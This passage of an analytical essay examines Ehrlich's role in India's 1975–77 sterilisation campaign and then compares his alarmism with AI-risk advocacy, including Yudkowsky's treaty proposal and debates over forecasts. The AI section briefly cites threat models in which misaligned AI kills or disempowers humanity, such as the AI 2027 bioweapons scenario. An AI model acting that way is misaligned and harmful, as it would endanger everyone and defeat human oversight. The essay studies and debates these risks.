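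Alexander's figure of "about eight million" sterilisations over two years is the total for the second year alone, 8.13 million. The two years together come to 10.8 million, though the first began almost three months before the Emergency. The BBC's figure of about six million in one year probably counts only men, who made up roughly 75% of the patients, or about 6.1 million. Smithsonian magazine has the right one-year total, eight million, but wrongly assigns it to 1975.

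Nobody knows how many of these people were willing. When a member of parliament asked in 2025 whether official records separate voluntary operations from forced ones, the ministry gave only combined totals. Doctors did 5.5 million more operations in 1976–77 than in the year before, which roughly indicates how many resulted from the pressure. This increase supports Alexander's guess that well under half were voluntary. But some people would have accepted the higher payments freely, and some of the earlier operations were hardly voluntary either.

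The ministry's answer also lists 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised. Sur gives 1,778 deaths. These figures depend on people reporting cases, and the families most exposed to the campaign were poor and had good reason to fear officials, so the real numbers are probably higher.

Voters removed Indira Gandhi in March 1977. Malkin, in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, reported for Time that sterilisation contributed more than anything else to her defeat. The damage to public medicine may have lasted much longer. Sur finds that an average increase in sterilisations above the previous level lowers the use of public clinics today by about 19 percentage points, in a sample where 44% of households use them. To test whether the link is causal, he uses each state's distance from Delhi as a proxy for the campaign's intensity there, and checks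 that distance was unrelated to earlier sterilisation rates, population growth and voting. Something else that varies with distance could still explain part of the result, but people would have an obvious reason to avoid the clinics that had sterilised their parents.

### Did Ehrlich cause it?

By the time Ehrlich published his book, India had been trying to reduce births for more than fifteen years. The historian Gyan Prakash, in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, describes Indian writers debating the subject in the 1930s, including one who called for either voluntary or coercive sterilisation. The country's first five-year plan, which began in 1951, included population control. In the early 1960s Maharashtra ran mobile vasectomy camps with a carnival atmosphere meant to build group pressure, and in 1966 the central government began paying states for every operation. When famine struck Bihar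 in 1966–67, hungry people went to the camps for the money.

The American foundations also got involved early. The Ford Foundation's representative in Delhi, Douglas Ensminger, began lobbying the health minister in 1955, and John D. Rockefeller III personally paid for two experts to advise her. Ford made its first large grant in 1959. Alexander says Ford and Rockefeller provided "much of the funding", but Ford approved $5 million during the 1961–66 plan, when India's own family planning budget was 270 million rupees, or about $57 million at the exchange rate of the time. Ford's influence came more from its consultants inside the health ministry than from its money. The Breakthrough Institute says Ensminger joined in after Ehrlich's book created a climate of fear, but he had already been lobbying for thirteen years when the book was published. He left India in 1970.

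Alexander lists Lyndon Johnson among Ehrlich's supporters, but Johnson put pressure on India before Ehrlich became influential. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that a study by the economist Stephen Enke reached Johnson in 1965 and convinced him to withhold food aid from India despite the threat of famine. Enke claimed that paying poor people to accept sterilisation or a coil did 250 times as much for development as other aid. Johnson discussed population with Indira Gandhi when she visited in 1966. No record of their conversations survives, so Alexander goes too far in saying what Johnson told her. Prakash nevertheless has no doubt that the Americans used aid as leverage. Ehrlich's book had attracted little attention by the time Johnson left office in January 1969, and it became a bestseller only after Ehrlich appeared on the *Tonight Show* in February 1970.

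Even the proposal to sterilise men with more than three children came from India. Sripati Chandrasekhar, who became health minister in 1967, wanted to make the operation compulsory for them, but the cabinet refused. In his passage, Ehrlich, an American, complains that this plan had not gone ahead and urges his own government to back Chandrasekhar.

The programme kept growing after 1968, but many factors closer to the Indian government than Ehrlich help explain why. In 1970 a Ford report to the government speculated about compulsory sterilisation. Annual male sterilisations rose from 1.3 million in 1970–71 to 3.1 million in 1972–73, then fell when the oil crisis cut budgets. Using the Shah Commission's archive, Williams (2014) concludes in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* that the Emergency campaign grew out of Indira Gandhi's drive against poverty, because Indian planners had long believed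 that development required fewer births. The Emergency then removed most of the people who might have stopped the campaign.

India would very probably have carried out the sterilisation campaign even if Ehrlich had never written about population. He may have made Western donors more comfortable with it. The World Bank's president, Robert McNamara, remarked that India was "at long last" dealing with its population problem, and Ehrlich's famous book predicting mass starvation may have made such remarks easier to defend. But the Bank was already recommending payments for sterilisation by 1966, before McNamara became its president and before the book was published.

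Ehrlich therefore bears little of the responsibility for causing the campaign, but he did endorse forced sterilisation. He told Smithsonian magazine that he was not responsible for the abuses, and he had never called for the campaign's brutality, its targeting of the poor, or the sterilisation of teenagers and men with one child. But he did recommend compulsory vasectomies for millions of men, which would have required some way of dealing with those who refused, such as the one used at Uttawar.

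### Whether anyone held it against him

Alexander wrote in 2023 that "no one cares" what Ehrlich had recommended. The honours Ehrlich had received supported this claim, and some even rewarded his warnings. The MacArthur Foundation's *About Paul's Work* praises him as "a pioneer in alerting the public to the problems of overpopulation". A review of Connelly's 2008 history of population control, excerpted in the History News Network's *Matthew Connelly*, calls population planners "inexcusably quiet" about forced sterilisation.

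But some people had cared for decades. Betsy Hartmann's *Reproductive Rights and Wrongs* attacked population programmes in 1987, and Connelly's book did so at length. Several years before Alexander's essay, Smithsonian magazine interviewed Ehrlich and wrote that his book had fuelled a crusade that led to human rights abuses. The Sierra Club, which had commissioned Ehrlich's book, had also closed its population programme.

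Ehrlich conceded very little. He said in 2009 that *The Population Bomb* had been "way too optimistic". In 2015 he compared letting women have as many babies as they want to letting people throw rubbish into a neighbour's garden. He told Smithsonian magazine that he would leave out the book's scenarios if he could write it again, but what he regretted was how people had quoted him. In 2023 he admitted to some mistakes "but no basic ones", and the Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point* criticised him for that claim after his death.

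Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (Dorling, 2026), in the journal Nature, said that the Ehrlichs' work had encouraged mass sterilisation in India and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. It also credited the book with helping to spread contraception and abortion rights. *Paul Ehrlich was catastrophically wrong* (Evans, 2026), in the online magazine spiked, reported that both right and left had condemned him, and compared him with the pre-war eugenics movement, much as Alexander had. Kovarik's warmer piece mentioned forced sterilisation as something Ehrlich might "perhaps" have resorted to. Stanford's notice, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), said that his book "advocated population control".

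The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published its tribute to Ehrlich on 18 November. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, published in the magazine The Argument, Demsas (2026) objected that the tribute called him a "visionary" without explaining the vision. By her account, it gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph, put "failed predictions" in quotation marks and left out his plans for India, which she thought deserved a paragraph "alongside the butterflies". She is right about the omission, because a scientific journal that praises someone's public influence ought to mention what he used it for. In her subtitle, she asks how many billions of people someone has to "wish dead" before it comes up in a eulogy. This is less fair, because Ehrlich predicted mass death and wanted to prevent it.

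Population Connection, a group that Ehrlich helped found, defended him in March but conceded more than the journal did. Nater (2026), in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, argues that he was right about environmental damage and that the Green Revolution only shifted the burden of feeding people onto nature. But she says his book "regrettably promoted coercive population control" if voluntary methods failed, and calls this a valid criticism. She was surprised that most of the hostile coverage focused on the famines that never came. If she is right about the coverage, many of Ehrlich's critics even in 2026 minded the bad forecast more than the forced sterilisation, which supports Alexander's point.

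## The comparison with AI-risk advocacy

Before Alexander published his essay, critics had already compared Ehrlich's movement with AI-risk advocacy, the public campaign for measures to prevent advanced AI from killing or disempowering humanity. In spring 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in Time magazine that building a superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The same week, Pessimists Archive printed his lines beside Ehrlich's in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) and called both men fearmongers. It blamed belief in Ehrlich for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. The claim about India is shaky, because India's programme began before Ehrlich's book was published.

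Alexander's essay never mentions AI, but some of its readers did. In the *ACX* thread on The Motte, one reader argued that AI is a different kind of danger from overpopulation, and another disputed almost every step of that argument. In the essay's own comments, one person mentioned AI only in passing, granting that it might advance so soon that better human genes wouldn't matter.

The comparison returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) put his warning next to Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve. Coxon's warning is more careful than Ehrlich's forecast because it describes only what could happen, but that also makes it harder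 to prove wrong.

In November the computer scientist Ben Recht took up the theme for his graduate seminar on forecasting. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) traces a line from *The Population Bomb* through *The Limits to Growth*, which added computer simulations, to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Besides his concern about accuracy, Recht argues, borrowing from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, that such forecasts turn choices about values into technical questions, so that people without the approved expertise lose their say.

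The psychologist Steven Pinker was answering Alexander himself, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied in October, and on 23 November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, continued the argument at length. He begins with *AI 2027* rather than Ehrlich, taking up the passage in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The two men may be closer on policy than they sound. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, concludes that both want AI regulated and neither wants it banned, which sets Alexander apart from Yudkowsky.

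### Do failed prophecies count against a new one?

Ehrlich was wrong about famine, and many others have wrongly predicted other disasters. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was heading inevitably for nuclear war. The first example offers little reassurance, because the next war did come and killed tens of millions of people, even though armies hardly used the chemical weapons that people had feared.

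Alexander answered this kind of argument in 2024, after someone reasoned that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI would too. He called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument. Anyone can reply with dangers that people should have taken more seriously, such as tobacco or lead in petrol. A list of false alarms proves something only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and nobody who offers such a list has counted both. Alexander admitted that his own side also argues from single cases. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, for example, likes to tell how Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of one.

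Another problem with using the record against extinction forecasts is that nobody would have survived to point to one that came true. People would therefore see a perfect record of failure whether or not the danger was real.

Ehrlich's mistake of extending a trend as if nobody would respond to it is still worth learning from. AI forecasters extend trends too, and so far this has worked better than scepticism. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures like GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. The next model, GPT-4, did this easily. But extending a trend in AI's capabilities doesn't establish whether AI will kill people. According to an article in Lawfare, the central thesis of Yudkowsky's recent book is unproven because it depends on three open questions. More progress on benchmarks doesn't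 settle those questions.

This time, the people responding to the trend may speed it up instead of stopping it. Recht argues that AI companies are spending trillions of dollars to make the doomsayers' forecasts true, and calls scenarios like *AI 2027* "design documents". He means this as a criticism of the forecasters, but it is also a reason to worry that at least the first half of the forecast will come true.

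One reader on The Motte argued that the two dangers differ because populations can shrink again, whereas commercial pressure will keep making AI smarter and no one will easily undo it. A second reader replied that customers want usable AI more than the smartest possible AI, and that in fifty years people will probably have better tools for monitoring it. The second reader also objected that counting only an uncontrollable system as "true" general intelligence builds the conclusion into the definition. This reader still thought the case for AI danger was "vastly better" than the one for overpopulation, though not ironclad.

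Yudkowsky's own failed predictions are more relevant than Ehrlich's. The philosopher Émile Torres lists several in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. In 1996 Yudkowsky expected computers to overtake humanity in 2021. He also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010 and that his own team would build a superintelligence around then. These failures are a good reason to distrust his dates but weak evidence about other people's estimates. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent. However, respected people also shared Ehrlich's views.

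Critics question whether anything could show the AI forecasts wrong. Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asked how many years the world has to go on not ending before a prophet gives up. Pessimists Archive repeats his question and predicts that Yudkowsky never will. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the charge of unfalsifiability in its title. But some current forecasts have dates. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now expects an AI that can match an AI company's research staff sometime in 2027. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gives a chance of "maybe 20%" that within a year, misaligned AI will have made normal life impossible.

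The AI Futures Project's forecast is easier to test than Shlegeris's. He gave a quiet year an 80% chance, so if the year passes quietly, someone who began by giving him and a complete sceptic even odds of being right should lower the probability that he is right only from 50% to about 44%. If 2027 ends without the AI researcher, that will be much stronger evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast.

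### What certainty would permit

The more serious worry is what people will do if they believe the forecast. On the first page of *The Population Bomb*, reprinted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), Ehrlich calls mass death unavoidable and within a few lines writes that "the cancer itself must be cut out". Pessimists Archive heard "grim echoes" of this in Yudkowsky's Time article, in which he asked governments to track every GPU sold (GPUs are the chips that run AI) and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

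In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky told the New York Times he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. The following year he described MIRI's draft treaty, which would gather the expensive chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

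That description comes from Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April after someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The essay is his fullest answer to people who accuse him of calling for violence. He grants that a treaty rests on force, but says that lawful force comes from a few known sources and that people can avoid it by learning the rules, while private violence offers nobody that protection. He also argues that private violence wouldn't work, because if attackers ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips instead. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work however sure the parent was of the diagnosis.

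This argument against going from certainty to terrorism works only for people who accept his account of the industry. Someone who thinks an attack would delay AI by a few months might not accept it. Some sympathetic readers were also uneasy that he relied so much on whether terrorism is effective. When people asked whether he would support terrorism if it did work, he denied having said that he would and pointed them to his older essay against letting ends justify means.

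Yudkowsky's distinction between states and individuals sounds a lot like the one Coria drew in defending Ehrlich, but his test is harder to pass. Coria asks whether the proper authority decided in the proper way, while Yudkowsky asks whether the people facing the force can avoid it. Carrie Buck got a hearing and a Supreme Court ruling, but nothing she could have done would have prevented the operation. An Indian father could often keep his wages or his ration card, but only by being sterilized, so obeying was itself the injury. A company that obeys a chip treaty loses the use of some machines. Yudkowsky also concedes that predictable force can be "terribly unjust", which is hard to say under Coria's argument.

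The test breaks down in the most extreme case of Yudkowsky's own proposal. He imagines North Korea, which he credits with about fifty nuclear bombs, building an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips. He says the United States and China should first warn North Korea and then, if diplomacy fails, destroy the building with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but if it did, the people it hit would have had no rule to learn and no way to comply.

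A country that never signed the treaty hasn't consented to it. Supporters point out that governments have long kept air raids on nuclear enrichment plants as an option. Opponents reply that countries rarely go to war over arms treaties. Enforcing the treaty against a country that hasn't signed somewhat resembles Ehrlich's plan, which, as Demsas stresses, included pressing India's government to sterilise its own citizens. Both involve foreign pressure, but the treaty would be enforced against data centres rather than people's bodies.

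### An illustration with expected deaths

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a measure would cost 1,000 lives and that the event it guards against would kill all 8 billion people alive. Let *p* be the chance that the measure prevents the event. On expected deaths alone, the measure is worth taking when

*p* × 8,000,000,000 > 1,000

so any *p* above 1 in 8 million is enough. A measure that cost a million lives would need better than 1 in 8,000. A war that killed 100 million people would need better than 1 in 80.

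This reasoning rules out very little. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 8 million from 1 in 8 billion, or from zero, so anyone who wants the measure can choose a *p* that justifies it. The measure might also bring the disaster closer, perhaps by driving research into secret, and a 1 in 8 million chance of that would cancel the whole benefit without preventing the 1,000 deaths.

When the stakes are ordinary, the arithmetic rules out extreme measures, and a bad estimate does limited damage. As the stakes grow, it rules out fewer of them, until the only restraint left is a fixed limit on what governments may do to people. Doubt about one's own estimate matters more for the same reason. People who overestimate *p* are the most likely to act on it, and they will feel no less sure than anyone else.

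Most AI-risk advocates don't rely on tiny probabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Wennerberg. But *p* is the chance that the danger is real multiplied by the chance that the proposed measure would stop it, and Hubinger's estimate covers only the first. Ehrlich's plan failed on the second, since sterilisation could not have prevented the famine he predicted. Robbins quotes Pinker calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points". That is too dismissive, since a rough estimate is better than none, but the estimate is still just as rough after it is multiplied by 8 billion.

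Counting deaths also leaves out the later damage to the cause's reputation. In the 2023 argument over airstrikes, one commenter warned that if governments fought a nuclear war over AI alignment, people would think much worse of "alignment" than they now do of "eugenics", and with better reason.

Firm limits are also risky, because if the danger is real and only a forbidden measure would avert it, keeping to the limit would mean everyone dies. So it matters a great deal where the limit is set. A chip treaty would work just as well if it ruled out permanent interference with people's bodies, but ruling out airstrikes would remove its last means of enforcement. Advocates and critics disagree about whether to accept that loss.

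### Torres and "digital eugenics"

In Truthdig, Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares campaign against extinction while hoping that "posthuman" digital minds will eventually replace the human species. Torres calls this "digital eugenics" and considers it more extreme than the old eugenics, which aimed to improve human beings rather than replace them.

Some of the evidence is strong. MIRI wrote in 2024 that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that it wants humanity to build them once it knows how to do so safely. Readers might not expect this position from the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky saying he would be willing to sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life. In another conversation, Yudkowsky wondered whether it would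 be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have "transhuman" ones. This remark comes closest to eugenics in the usual sense, because it concerns which children people ought to have.

Yudkowsky answers that nobody faces the trade-off in the first of those quotations. On the second subject, he said he could see the case for letting existing people refuse brain upgrades, and he doesn't propose forcing anyone in the passages Torres quotes. His public argument for a treaty doesn't depend on the posthuman future either. He argues that a superintelligence built in one country would kill people on the other side of the world who never agreed to the risk.

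Torres accepts most of that argument. They think an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone, though they don't believe one is close. They want a permanent ban, whereas MIRI wants a long delay, so a reader could fully agree with Torres's criticism and want a stricter treaty as a result. The criticism matters more for what happens after a pause. Somebody would have to decide when AI was safe enough to build and what to build it for, and people who don't share Yudkowsky's hopes for the future have good reason to want a say in that.

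### The cases side by side

| | Eugenic sterilisation in Virginia | India's campaign, 1975–77 | Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces coercion | Inmates of state institutions | Mostly poor men, and public employees | Owners of advanced chips; bystanders too, if enforcement leads to war |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No | Rarely | Governments can lift a ban, but not reverse deaths from airstrikes or delayed medicines |
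| What could show the forecast wrong | Arithmetic available since 1908 | The 1970s passing without Ehrlich's famines | Missed milestones, such as an AI researcher in 2027; an undated extinction forecast has no such test |
| Who decides | Institutional boards, with review by courts | A government ruling by emergency powers, and officials with targets | The countries that sign, including for countries that don't |
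| Is dissent protected? | In law, though Buck's own lawyer worked against her | No; the government jailed opponents and censored the press | In democracies, yes; a ban that covered research might also restrict publication |

The delayed medicines in the last column come from Pessimists Archive's objection that slowing AI would kill people whom AI-designed drugs could have saved. It is fair to count these deaths against slowing AI, and the patients who would die have no part in the argument.

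The table compares two things that governments did with one that advocates have asked for. As of late 2026, the treaty is still a proposal. The White House Accord, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. It doesn't put chips under international supervision or give any government new power to punish a company that breaks its commitments.
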